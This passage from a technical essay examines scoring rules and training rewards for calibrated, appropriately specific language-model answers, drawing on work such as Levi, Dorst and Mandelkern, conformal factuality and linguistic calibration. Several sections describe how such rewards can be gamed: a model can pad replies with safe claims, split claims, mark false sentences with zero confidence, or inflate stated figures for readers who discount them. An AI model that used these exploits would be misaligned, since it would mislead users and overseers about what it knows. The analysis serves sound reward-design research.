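An example like theirs shows why. Suppose a model gives 50% to the 1900s, nothing to the 1910s, and the rest evenly to the following three decades. The shortest interval with at least 50% is the 1900s. Now move a tiny amount of probability from the 1900s to the 1910s. The 1900s fall just short of 50%, so the shortest interval becomes the twenty years covering both decades. A suitable score would have to give the single decade a clearly better expected score under the original belief. Expected scores change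 only slightly when beliefs do, so the single decade would still have the better expected score after the change, even though the twenty-year interval is now the correct report. The proofs cover beliefs with gaps of this kind and beliefs about whole numbers. Whether a suitable score exists for smoother beliefs, such as mixtures of normal distributions, remains open.

The smallest set of towns with at least 60% probability has a similar problem. The right reply is "A" when A's probability is just above 60%, and "A" plus the runner-up when it is just below, so the two replies must have equal expected scores at exactly 60%. Because expected scores are linear in the probabilities, the difference between these two scores can depend only on A's probability, whether the runner-up is B or C. The difference between the expected scores of "A or B" and "A or C" therefore also depends only on A's probability,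 so the score cannot reward naming whichever of B and C is more likely.

Accepting any set with enough probability does not help. In *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019), Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues distinguish two tasks when several reports are correct. A selective forecast gives any one of them, and an exhaustive forecast gives them all. They prove that, under mild conditions, a score can exist for at most one of these tasks. The main condition is that the correct reports under one belief can be some, but not all, of those under another.

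For intervals with at least 90% probability, a score exists only if the task is to report every such interval. The obstacle to rewarding just one also applies to sets of answers. Suppose two sets, A and B, both qualify under one belief, so they must tie, but only A qualifies under another belief, so A must score higher. Under a mixture of the two beliefs, the expected scores are averages, so A still scores higher. But if the mixture is close enough to the first belief, both sets may still have more than 90% probability and should tie.

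For the likeliest answer, only the selective task is possible, which is to name one likeliest answer even if several tie. If A and B are equally likely, the 1-or-0 reward makes either one a best reply. No score can make the model name both when they tie but only the likelier one when they differ. Any score that leads a model to reply "A or B" must also favour that reply over some range of unequal probabilities, as a deduction for each answer named does.

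Fixing the size of the answer avoids these difficulties. If the model must name exactly two towns, or an interval of exactly ten years, a reward of 1 for including the truth leads it to choose the towns or interval most likely to include it. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that for intervals this is essentially the only score that works. A developer can therefore set the penalty for each answer or the number of answers, but the share of sets that contain the truth then depends on the questions. With a penalty of 0.1 per answer, the model does best to say "I don't know" to a question with twenty equally likely answers, because each has only a 0.05 chance of being right.

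### Broad answers that cannot be counted

To apply a penalty per answer, the grader has to count the answers, and a broad answer can be counted in more than one way. Suppose a region contains A and 300 of the minor places, and has probability 0.7. If the grader counts places, naming the region with a penalty of 0.1 per place scores 0.7 − 30.1 = −29.4. If the grader counts the region as one answer, it scores 0.6 and beats "A or B". "Somewhere in the world" then scores 0.9, the highest score. *Guessing as Compression* gives "Some country will win the world cup" as an example of the empty guess that wins when only probability matters.

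The philosopher Isaac Levi addressed this in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). As Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, explains, Levi treats accepting an answer as a decision that should maximise a weighted average of its probability and its information. The information in an answer is 1 − M, where M is a second probability that measures only how much the answer leaves open. After rescaling, the value of an answer is

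P − qM,

where P is the answer's probability of being true and q is the inquirer's boldness. With q = 0, it is never worth going beyond what is certain. Levi requires q to be at most 1, so that accepting a contradiction is never better than leaving the question open.

Olsson's example is a liquid that will turn red with probability 0.9, white with 0.09 or blue with 0.01. If M is one third for each colour, this is a set score with a penalty of q/3 for each colour included, where q is the boldness. At a boldness of 0.3, the penalty is 0.1 and the best answer is "red". At 0.2, the penalty is about 0.067. This is less than white's probability, so the best answer becomes "red or white". Earlier theories by Carl Hempel and Levi allowed only a complete answer or no answer, but Levi's later rule also allows partial answers.

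Olsson objects that someone who wants to know the colour will not be satisfied with "red or white". But that answer does address the more modest question of how much one can conclude from the present evidence. A model's answer of "A or B" likewise reflects the evidence without settling the question, so the archivist looking for the engraver still has registers to check.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, start from the guesses that seem natural to people. In their example, Latif is choosing between four law schools, with probabilities of 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both sensible guesses about where he will go. A good guess never leaves out an answer that is more likely than one it includes, so "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a bad guess because it leaves out Harvard, even though it is slightly more probable than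 "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%).

To explain this, they give a true guess the value J^Q and a false guess the value 0. Q is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values information. A guess with probability P of being true therefore has an expected value of P × J^Q. The table shows this calculation for J = 5.

| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Expected value |
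|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 1.27 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 1.52 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 1.32 |
| Any of the four | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

"Yale or Harvard" is the best guess for any J between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" is the best guess above 10.25. Dorst and Mandelkern criticise Levi's rule for giving some possible answers a negative value and so ranking them below a contradiction. This is a weakness in a description of how people rank guesses, but it is useful in a reward for a language model, because an unlikely answer should score worse than an empty one.

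With hundreds of possible answers, the two rules nearly always agree on the engraver. If M is equal for all 402 places, Levi's rule deducts at most 1/402, or about 0.0025, for each place in the answer. "A or B" is the best reply for any boldness above 0.402, and "A" alone is never best. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's rule, "A or B" is best for any J between about 2 and 10⁷⁰, because adding a second town barely changes the share of places ruled out.

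How the alternatives are divided therefore matters a great deal. If the grader recognises only A (probability 0.4), B (0.2) and anywhere else (0.4), then at a boldness of 0.9, Levi's threshold for keeping an outcome is 0.3, so the best reply is "anywhere but B". Dorst and Mandelkern accept that good guesses depend on the question, and think this matches ordinary practice. For example, "Yale" is the natural reply to "Where will Latif go?", but "no" is the natural reply to "Will he go to Yale?". *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that rational inquiry requires answers to such pairs of questions to agree, and that appealing to context does not remove the conflict. In *Better permissible guesses* (2024), Linnemann and Azhar keep the trade-off between probability and specificity but base it on how the sciences handle such trade-offs, without assigning values to guesses.

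### Measuring specificity against a baseline

A reference distribution, or baseline, can replace the count. It gives each possible answer the probability that someone who knows little about the question would assign to it. A broad answer has a high baseline probability because such a person could easily get it right.

The logarithmic score shows the effect most clearly when the model states its probabilities. If the model gives an answer probability r and the baseline gives it b, the score is ln(r/b) when that answer is true. If none of the named answers is true, the score compares the model's remainder with the baseline's in the same way. These scores use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. Suppose the baseline is 0.01 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.00245 for each of the 400 minor places. The honest reply "A, 40%" then earns, on average,

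0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) ≈ 1.18 nats.

| Reply | Plain logarithmic score | Relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Names nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The region, 70% | −0.61 | 0.005 |
| A, 40% | −0.67 | 1.18 |
| A, 40%; B, 20% | −1.05 | 1.72 |
| All 402 places with their probabilities | −3.45 | 1.72 |

The plain score again favours saying nothing. Scoring relative to the baseline rewards naming A and B. Naming the region adds almost nothing because its baseline probability is already 74.5%. Listing the minor places adds nothing because the model has no information about which of them is likelier than its baseline probability. Naming one of them at 99% would lose 4.59 nats on average.

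The score divides the probability left over from the named answers among the unnamed ones in proportion to the baseline. This gives a complete distribution, whose logarithmic score differs from the baseline-relative score only by an amount the model cannot influence. Naming another answer replaces the baseline's estimate for it with the model's own probability, so a model that reports its probabilities honestly never lowers its expected score by being more specific.

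When an answer states no confidence, the grader has to assume a probability. If it treats every plain assertion as 90% confident, "A or B" earns 1.37 nats on average, "A" earns 0.42 and naming the region loses 0.15. Stating a minor place as fact loses 2.29, so declining to answer scores better than fabricating an answer. But "A or B", the highest-scoring reply, is right only 60% of the time, even though the grader treats it as 90% confident. The baseline measures how specific an answer is, so it cannot supply the confidence that the model left out.

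One objection is that whoever chooses the baseline decides what counts as informative. If the baseline had given A a probability of 0.3, perhaps because most engravers of the period came from there, "A, 40%" would score only 0.02 nats. Yona and colleagues note that one can often guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name. This guess would be rewarded as knowledge only if the baseline ignored names.

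The effect of a poor baseline depends on whether the reply includes probabilities. If it does, honest probabilities are best for any given list whatever the baseline, and a poor baseline mainly distorts how much different replies earn. But a poor baseline can change which reply is best when replies contain only bare answers. Suppose M in Levi's rule is a baseline of 0.45 for A and 0.01 for B, with the rest spread evenly, and the boldness is 1. "B" alone is then worth 0.19, while "A or B" is worth only 0.14. The best reply leaves out A, the most likely town, because its baseline is too high.

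Dorst and Mandelkern reject probability-based measures of information for a related reason. Learning that Latif chose NYU would be more surprising than learning that he chose Yale, but both answer the question equally completely. Counting alternatives equally treats the two answers alike, but the result depends on how someone has listed the alternatives. Neither measure is neutral when a model answers an open question without stating its confidence, so it seems safer to use a baseline only when the model does state it.

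### Answers at several levels of detail

In 2024, Yona and colleagues built a test that gives credit for broader answers without a baseline. They used a language model to list correct answers, from specific to broad, for each of 12,452 questions about people, places and works. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer that matches entry i in the list counts as accurate and earns exp(−λ(i − 1)) for informativeness, where λ sets how quickly the value falls as answers get broader.

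They also tried to get broader answers by having the model answer each question several times and then state what the answers had in common. With the medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, this reduced the share of wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%, about the same as telling the model it could say "I don't know". But the model declined only 7% of questions, compared with 20% when told it could say "I don't know", and gave broad correct answers to 20%, compared with 5%. Accuracy also no longer fell on obscure subjects once broader answers counted as correct, though such answers are easier to guess.

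Used as a reward, the informativeness score would have the same fault as the 1-or-0 reward, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. On the engraver question, if the region is the second level, naming the region has a higher expected reward than answering "A" when 0.7 × exp(−λ) exceeds 0.4, which happens when λ is below 0.56. The score can therefore encourage a broader answer, but never a refusal. A grader that gives full credit for broad answers has the opposite problem, because a more specific answer earns nothing extra. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, instructs its grader to accept a less specific answer if it still answers the question.

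### What conformal guarantees promise

Conformal methods use questions with known answers to set how broad an answer should be. The developer orders the possible replies to each question from narrow to broad, checks how broad they must be to include the truth on, say, 90% of these questions, and uses that setting for new questions. With a small correction for sample size, the new answers include the truth at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

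Jiang and colleagues describe two earlier versions for text. Conformal language modelling, by Quach and colleagues, generates several replies so that the set is likely to contain an acceptable one. Conformal factuality, by Mohri and Hashimoto, splits a long reply into claims and removes the uncertain ones until what is left is likely to be correct. Removing claims is of little use when the reply is a single short answer, so Jiang and colleagues make the claim vaguer instead. Their method has five steps:

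- The model, Llama 3 8B, answers the question 100 times.
- A stronger model, GPT-4o, groups the answers by meaning.
- Starting from the most common answer, it adds the ones closest in meaning. For the date of Brexit, it would add "2019" to "2020" before "2016", even if "2016" were more common.
- GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the chosen answers and excludes the rest.
- A statistical test on calibration questions determines what share of the 100 answers the claim must cover to reach the target accuracy.

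On SimpleQA and on a set of real search queries, accuracy on new questions was within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA it was close to the lower limit, which suggests that the method did not make claims much vaguer than the guarantee required. Jiang and colleagues also report that a small model using their approach was more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. But their grader did not penalize vagueness, and GPT-4o's answers were specific, so the comparison does not show that the small model knew more.

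The guarantee holds on average over questions like those used for calibration. A method that is always right on half of the questions and right 80% of the time on the other half meets a 90% target, but it falls short of that target for users who ask the harder questions. The guarantee may not hold if the kind of question changes. It also depends on the grader that marked the calibration answers, and it does not cover how useful the answers are.

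A guarantee also doesn't reward the model for being honest or specific. A system that replied "somewhere in the world" to 90% of birthplace questions and invented a town for the rest would meet a 90% coverage target. Training a model to maximise coverage would therefore reward vague answers. A set score rewards the model for including the likely answers and leaving out the rest, but it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. A developer can use both by training with a score and then calibrating the finished model.

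Jiang and colleagues used examples from their method to train Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims to meet a required level of confidence. At the lowest level, the model kept the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, and at a higher level it gave only the year. At a still higher level, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which gives almost no information. A guarantee of accuracy does not rule out such a claim, but it would earn hardly any credit if scored against a baseline.

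### Trading detail for accuracy in longer replies

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure both accuracy and how much information a vaguer reply retains. Their method splits a long reply into single claims and asks the model for its confidence in each. For each doubtful claim, the model writes increasingly vague versions and gives its confidence in each, and a program picks the most specific version whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. The reader sees only the resulting text, but the choice of version still depends on the model's stated probabilities.

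They measure information by the number of things that fit a claim. Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The information in "born in London" is

1 − ln(20,313)/ln(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39,

compared with 0.28 for "born in England". This is a baseline measure in which every person in Wikidata is equally likely. It equals the negative logarithm of the share of people who fit the claim, divided by the logarithm of the total number of people. It therefore depends on whom Wikidata happens to include, and Goren and colleagues warn against treating it as a universal definition of information.

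They tested five models on biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas, and checked the claims with an automatic fact-checker that searches Wikipedia. To compare methods, they plotted the share of wrong claims against the information retained and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. The table shows these areas, multiplied by 100, for making doubtful claims vaguer and for deleting them.

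| Replies | Model | Deleting doubtful claims | Making them vaguer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 |
| Biographies | Average of five models | 47.19 | 38.50 |
| Other subjects | GPT-5.2 | 13.99 | 12.50 |
| Other subjects | Average of five models | 25.77 | 22.13 |

Making claims vaguer gave better results for every model on both kinds of question. Much of the benefit came from handling claims separately. When the models revised each doubtful claim without first writing a series of vaguer versions, the results were only 7% to 8% worse on average, and slightly better for one model on biographies.

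Asking models to control the level of detail themselves worked poorly. Goren and colleagues put the confidence threshold into the instructions for writing or revising a whole reply, but found no meaningful trade-off between detail and accuracy. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar result with Llama 3 without additional training, which tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whatever level of confidence they requested. Both teams got better control by having a program choose the level of detail. Jiang and colleagues also improved control by training the model on examples.

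Goren and colleagues also give a procedure, inspired by conformal prediction, for choosing a threshold to meet a target error rate. In repeated tests that used 30% of the prompts for calibration, the actual error rates were close to the targets, with some variation. To check whether the vaguer replies were still useful, the researchers had people and language models compare them with the originals. The judges generally preferred the vaguer replies, though how strongly depended on which model had written them.

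## Scoring long answers by what a reader would believe, or claim by claim

A paragraph about the engraver might give a birthplace, a decade of birth, a teacher and a few famous prints, with a different degree of doubt about each. No single confidence level fits the whole paragraph, and a grader can't sensibly mark it right or wrong. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge such a text by its effect on a reader. The reader reads the paragraph and forecasts the answer to a related question, and the model's reward is a proper score of that forecast.

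### From a paragraph to a forecast

Suppose the model writes a text, and its user later faces a question on the same topic. A function called the reader takes the question and the text and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the true answer. The text can have any length or form, because the reward depends only on that probability. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so the model maximizes its expected reward by writing a text that leads the reader to assign the model's own probabilities.

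Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if its texts let a given reader make calibrated forecasts. This depends on the reader too, so a text could be calibrated for one reader and misleading for another.

The table applies the idea to the engraver example. The reader starts with the baseline probabilities used earlier to measure specificity, which give towns A and B 1% each. The last column shows the average improvement in the reader's logarithmic score, in nats.

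| Text | Reader's probability for A afterwards | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know where the engraver was born" | 1% | 0 |
| "The engraver was certainly born in A" | 99% | −0.92 |
| "The engraver was born in A" | 90% | 0.42 |
| "The engraver was probably born in A" | 75% | 0.90 |
| "The engraver was possibly born in A" | 30% | 1.15 |
| "There is a 40% chance that it was A" | 40% | 1.18 |
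| "40% A, 20% B, otherwise somewhere obscure" | 40% | 1.72 |

"Possibly" does almost as well as the exact figure, and false certainty leaves the reader worse off than silence. But stating A flatly still beats "I don't know" here, because A is much more likely than this reader thought. Stating one of the minor places as fact still loses, as it did against the baseline.

Calibration matters because people act on forecasts. Suppose a reader loses 1 for a wrong answer, β for declining to answer, and nothing for a right answer. A reader who takes the forecast at face value answers when its top probability exceeds 1 − β. Band and colleagues use a theorem by Zhao and others to show that, if the top probabilities are calibrated, no other threshold gives a lower average loss, and the reader can calculate the expected loss in advance.

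### Training with a simulated reader

Nobody has a large record of what people read and which questions they later faced. Band and colleagues therefore took questions from TriviaQA and had a language model turn each into a request for a paragraph on its subject. Training then had two stages:

- **Summary distillation.** Llama 2 7B wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude 2 merged them into one, with statements of confidence that reflected how often each claim had appeared. The team fine-tuned Llama on requests and summaries of this kind, using 10,000 training questions.
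- **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote paragraphs for 40,000 further requests, and a simulated reader's forecasts determined the reward.

The simulated reader consists of two models trained to imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists every answer the paragraph gives to the question, and the other assigns each a probability. Any answer not on the list gets a probability of 0. Because the list comes from the paragraph, the method doesn't need a list of all possible answers in advance.

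The separate probabilities need not add up to 1, so the reward subtracts λ times the gap between their total and 1. Scaling up honest probabilities until they total Z raises the logarithmic score by ln Z but incurs a penalty of λ(Z − 1). Since ln Z is never more than Z − 1, any λ above 1 makes the inflation a loss. Band and colleagues prove that the corrected reward is strictly proper and set λ to 5. They also raise zero probabilities to 0.0001, which keeps the logarithm from falling below about −9.2.

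The proof assumes that the reader can get the right probability for every possible answer, which fails when the text leaves some answers out. Suppose the paragraph gives A 40%, B 20% and "somewhere else" 40%, and the reader lists "somewhere else" as an answer. The probabilities add up to 1, but a minor place gets no credit when it is the right answer, and the average score is −4.37. A paragraph that gives A 67% and B 33% scores higher, at −4.07. The reward is thus higher for making the named answers add up to 1, a habit that Puri and colleagues saw in their lists.

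A paragraph that offers no answer gets the lowest score: −9.2 for the missing answer and another −5 because the total is 0. Stating a minor place as certain scores about −9.2. Naming A with some doubt scores higher than either, so the reward does not favour fabrication overall, but the model never gains by declining to answer. Using a reader with some prior idea of the alternatives, like the one in the table above, would remove both faults, because that reader would spread the unclaimed probability over the unnamed places. Band and colleagues instead told their readers to ignore prior knowledge, because they were interested in people who rely heavily on the model.

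### What the training achieved

For comparison, Band and colleagues trained another copy of Llama with reinforcement learning to give correct answers, without any statements of confidence. The table shows accuracy followed by the readers' expected calibration error. Readers were simulated except in the second row. For biographies, both figures refer to individual claims.

| Test | Trained for correctness | After summary distillation | After reinforcement learning |
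|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

Comparing the last two columns tests the reward better than comparing against the first, because the model in the first column never expresses doubt. Its readers are certain of everything, so its calibration error equals its error rate. Between the last two columns, calibration improves on every row with no loss of accuracy, though most of the overall gain on TriviaQA came from the summaries. GPT-4, when asked to state its uncertainty, was right 77.7% of the time on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.212, twice that of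 the much smaller trained model.

The skill transferred only partly to science. Readers' average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the calibration error, so it was at most 76% on TriviaQA, 78% on SciQ and 73% on BioASQ. If the calibration errors were mostly overconfidence, readers were about equally confident on all three, although accuracy fell from 65% to 39%. The biography results are more impressive because the model had never trained on biographies and had to hedge many claims in one text. Band and colleagues attribute part of the biographies' higher accuracy, the improvement after distillation, to a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

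The later *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) also uses a reader, but without probabilities. A language model reads a long text and answers prepared questions, and the reward is the share it answers correctly. Using several questions per text, where Band and colleagues used one, lets the reward cover more of the text's content. But each answer is still scored 1 or 0, so the text gets no reward for hedging.

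### How readers take "probably"

The 75% for "probably" and 30% for "possibly" in the engraver table come from a 1990 study by Wallsten of how people interpret such words. Band and colleagues gave Claude the study's results for the biography test. The list runs from 5% for "almost impossible" to 95% for "almost certain", with 15% for "unlikely", 50% for "tossup" and 65% for "good chance" in between. Claude had to extrapolate for any other phrase, including "I believe" and "I am confident", which the trained model uses constantly. The calibration error for biographies therefore depends partly on how Claude interpreted those phrases.

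One number per phrase also hides disagreement between readers. If different people take the same word to mean different probabilities r, and the claim is true with probability p, then the average quadratic penalty is

average of (r − p)² = (average r − p)² + variance of r.

Suppose half of all readers take "probably" to mean 60% and half take it to mean 90%, and such claims are true 75% of the time. The average interpretation is correct, but no reader has a calibrated forecast. Each is off by 15 percentage points, so the penalty is 0.15² = 0.0225. Writing "75%" would avoid this penalty if everyone took the number literally, so a reward that used many different readers would push a model towards percentages. With only one simulated reader, interpretations wouldn't vary, and the model could settle on any wording that reader happens to interpret correctly.

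The human test partly rules that out, since the calibration error with people was 0.116, close to the simulated 0.108. But these were not typical readers, because Band and colleagues chose 15 of 117 crowdworkers by testing them on unambiguous passages, asked them to read literally, and later dropped five whose judgements agreed poorly with Claude's. Even so, the confidence that people inferred from a text correlated with Claude's at only 0.626, compared with 0.886 between two people on a small sample. Most of the model's hedges were percentages, so the study shows that careful readers can use stated numbers. It does not show whether "probably" would work as well, which Band and colleagues suggest for future work.

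Readers may also discount what they read. If people who see "40%" come away only 25% confident, a model that is 40% confident gets more reward by stating a higher figure. The reader then ends up with the right belief, but the sentence is false. Making the written number accurate requires scoring it directly, as RLCR does.

### Comparing a text with a reference text

Some tasks come with a good reference text instead of a list of questions. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) grades students' reviews of each other's homework against the instructor's reviews. A language model extracts the points that instructors raised about a problem, such as a missing step in a proof, then records whether each review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The frequency of each flaw in the instructors' reviews serves as the prior.

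The main rule they apply to text asks only whether the reviewer thinks a flaw more or less likely than the prior. Suppose 20% of submissions have the flaw. (These values follow the paper's description, in which someone who knows only the prior expects 1/2. Its printed formula has other constants, under which such a person would gain by denying the flaw.)

| Review | Flaw present | Flaw absent |
|---|---|---|
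| Reports the flaw | 1 | 0.375 |
| Denies the flaw | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reviewer who knows nothing beyond the 20% prior expects 0.5 from all three, so guessing neither gains nor loses. One who is 40% sure of the flaw expects 0.625 from reporting it as fact. The rule is proper for reporting whether a belief is above or below the prior, but it gives reviewers no reason to distinguish a 40% hunch from certainty. Wu and Hartline accept this by assuming that reviewers either know the truth or know nothing, which restricts hedging to "I don't know" or silence. That assumption suits homework reviews, where the evidence is on the page, but it suits the engraver badly because a bare "A" would be the best reply.

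The scores ranked reviews much as the instructor did, and matched students' overall grades better than the instructor's marks for the reviews did. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) searches among proper scoring rules for the one that best matches human judgments.

A score should be hard to game as well as agree with human ratings. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests scoring methods on reviews, summaries and answers rewritten in ways that add no information, such as padding the text or hedging or exaggerating every claim. Scores given directly by language models agreed best with human ratings, but these rewrites raised them significantly in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. On one set of long answers, exaggeration alone raised the scores from all four judging models.

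Their most robust alternative splits the reference into statements and uses a language model to judge which of them the text supports. It then subtracts the result of the same procedure on a reference for an unrelated task. Generic remarks tend to support statements from both references, so their effects cancel out. This score rose in none of the 30 tests. It estimates mutual information, which is how much the text reveals about its own reference, and rewriting the text without new knowledge cannot increase the true value. This guarantee does not extend to calibration, because the model judges only whether the text supports a statement, and the score does not require claims given a 40% probability to be true 40% of the time.

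### Summarizing the model's own answers

*SelfReflect* (2025) needs no reference. It measures how well a written summary conveys the distribution of answers that the model would give if asked many times. An ideal summary contains everything that a set of sampled answers reveals about the model's next answer. The test hides a word in a further answer and has a language model predict it twice, once from the samples and once from the summary. The score is the distance between the two predictions, so lower is better.

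Suppose the hidden word is the engraver's birthplace. Given many samples, the predictor would assign a probability of 0.4 to A, 0.2 to B and the rest to other places. Given the summary "A", it would assign nearly 1 to A, so the distance between the two predictions is about 0.6 if all places count as equally far apart. The summary "40% A, 20% B, otherwise somewhere obscure" would bring that distance close to 0.

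This rewards faithfulness to the model's own distribution, whether or not that distribution is right. If a model always answers B, then "B" is a perfect summary of its answers, even if B is wrong 80% of the time. Faithfulness is still half of what a developer needs. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' sampled answers are well calibrated, and a faithful summary of those samples would express that calibration in words. The summary distillation of Band and colleagues works on the same principle, and it cut readers' calibration error on TriviaQA to 0.166 before any reward for correct forecasts was applied.

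### A confidence for every sentence

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores confidence sentence by sentence, without a reader. The model writes a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and a language model with access to evidence rates the sentence's accuracy on the same scale. The reward is based on the two-outcome logarithmic score, averaged over the sentences. When Llama 3 8B was tested on biographies, its calibration error was 0.261 after supervised training and 0.111 after reinforcement learning. A second method, which trains on pairs of texts with better and worse confidences, reduced the error to 0.061. LUQ, an established method that compares repeated samples, had an error of 0.295 and took about 20 times as long.

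Zhang and colleagues say they do not penalize false sentences, as long as the model gives them low confidence. A model can therefore again score well by writing nonsense, this time by giving each false sentence 0% confidence. Under the reward in their published code, a plainly false sentence marked 0 earns 31.6 points, while an honest claim earns an average of 30.9 if it has a 90% chance of being true and 27.7 if it has a 40% chance. The code also adds an accuracy bonus of at most 1.5 points, which is too small to help any claim with less than about a 95% chance of being true.

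The trained models did not exploit this. Their texts were about as long and as accurate as before, and the 100 outputs read for each method showed no repetition or copied phrases. The method based on pairs cannot be exploited this way, because both texts in a pair contain the same sentences and differ only in the confidences, but it also cannot improve the sentences. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out more generally that a model can earn a good calibration score while writing many avoidable errors, if its confidence never affects what it writes.

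Wu and colleagues, who averaged rewards over thresholds for single answers, also tried giving each claim its own confidence. But their training reward compared only the product or the minimum of these confidences with the correctness of the whole response. Such a reward cannot identify which claim is doubtful, because confidences of 90% and 50% in two claims have the same product as 50% and 90%.

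In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train confidence and content separately. They first use corrected examples to teach the model how sure to be of each claim, and then reward the claims themselves with

sum over claims of (1 if true, 0 if false, minus 0.6).

The 0.6 works like the penalty per answer in a set, so a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. With this reward, Llama 3.1 8B reached 65.9% accuracy on claims in biographies, compared with 47.1% with an earlier method that rewarded factual precision, detail and relevance. A program can then delete claims whose stated confidence is below any chosen threshold. But the stated confidences in biographies were less well calibrated than estimates from the original model's token probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.189 compared with 0.124.

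Liu and Wang also tried a single reward for both goals, which added 1 minus the squared error of the confidence to each claim's score. About 95% of the stated confidences then exceeded 0.9. They attribute this to the growing share of true claims during training and to differences in content between sampled texts, which obscure differences in calibration. The formula also rewards the model for writing more claims. A claim whose stated confidence matches its probability p of being true earns 0.4 + p² on average, so even a claim that is certain to be false adds 0.4 when stated at 0% confidence. Adding 1 to the score would be harmless if every reply contained one answer. Their case for separate training rests mainly on its better ability to tell true claims from false ones (an AUROC of 0.667 against 0.620), since the calibration errors were similar, at 0.136 and 0.154.

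### Dropping, padding and splitting claims

When the score is a total or an average over claims, the model can raise it by changing which claims it makes. Suppose it believes with 80% probability that the engraver was born in the 1920s, and independently with 40% probability that the birthplace was A. It could make both claims or leave out the birthplace. It could also add two safe claims, such as that the engraver made prints and that the engraver used metal tools, each 99% likely. Or it could split the date into "born after 1919" and "born before 1930", each 90% likely. The table shows the average scores when the model reports its confidence honestly.

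| Text | Average Brier score | Sum of RLCR rewards | Cost of 0.6 per claim | Gain over a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and birthplace | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 2.54 |
| Birthplace dropped | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| Two safe claims added | −0.10 | 2.76 | 0.78 | 2.54 |
| Date split in two | −0.14 | 1.78 | 0.40 | 2.54 |

Averaging over claims, as in *LoVeC*, rewards all three tricks. Summing RLCR rewards discourages dropping the birthplace but strongly rewards padding and splitting. Subtracting a penalty for each claim encourages the model to drop the hard claim and still rewards easy ones, because a remark that is 99% likely to be true still adds 0.39 to the score, however uninformative it is. Raising the penalty doesn't solve this. At 1.0, which Liu and Wang found too conservative, no claim can raise the score. They instead rely on automatic checks that each claim is relevant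 and verifiable, warning that a model would otherwise be rewarded for true but irrelevant statements.

The score in the last column resists all three. It is the logarithmic score relative to a baseline of 10% for the 1920s, 45% each for earlier and later dates, and 1% for town A. The safe remarks earn nothing because the baseline already assigns them a probability of 99%. Splitting the date earns nothing extra as long as the grader scores the second half conditional on the first, because the two scores then add up to the score for the whole date.

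A reader-based score gives the same totals if the reader starts from this baseline and the grader asks about the date and the birthplace. The main advantage of scoring a reader's forecasts instead of claims is that the grader chooses the questions, so the number of claims in the text doesn't matter. But it takes more work, because every question needs a known answer, whereas a fact-checker can mark whatever claims the model makes.

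The choice of questions determines which claims the model learns to be calibrated about. If users ask about an engraver's technique nine times for every question about a birthplace, a reward that uses questions in the same proportions gives the birthplace a tenth of the weight, and a model with limited space will leave it out. In the training by Band and colleagues, the request for each paragraph already contained the one question used to score it. Asked about a boy who hides in a barrel of apples, their model gives *Treasure Island* 75% and divides the rest among other books. It then ends by stating with certainty that the tale is beloved by generations of readers, a claim that no question would test.

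## Who decides that an answer is correct

If the engraver was born in town A, a model might reply with the town's present name, its name at the time, or a long sentence that mentions it. A reward should score all of these replies the same, and a reply naming a neighbouring village differently. A person or program must sort texts into answer classes and decide which class is true, whether the reward scores a distribution, a list, a refusal or a reader's forecast. Mistakes at either step change which reply has the highest expected score.

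### Sorting texts into answers

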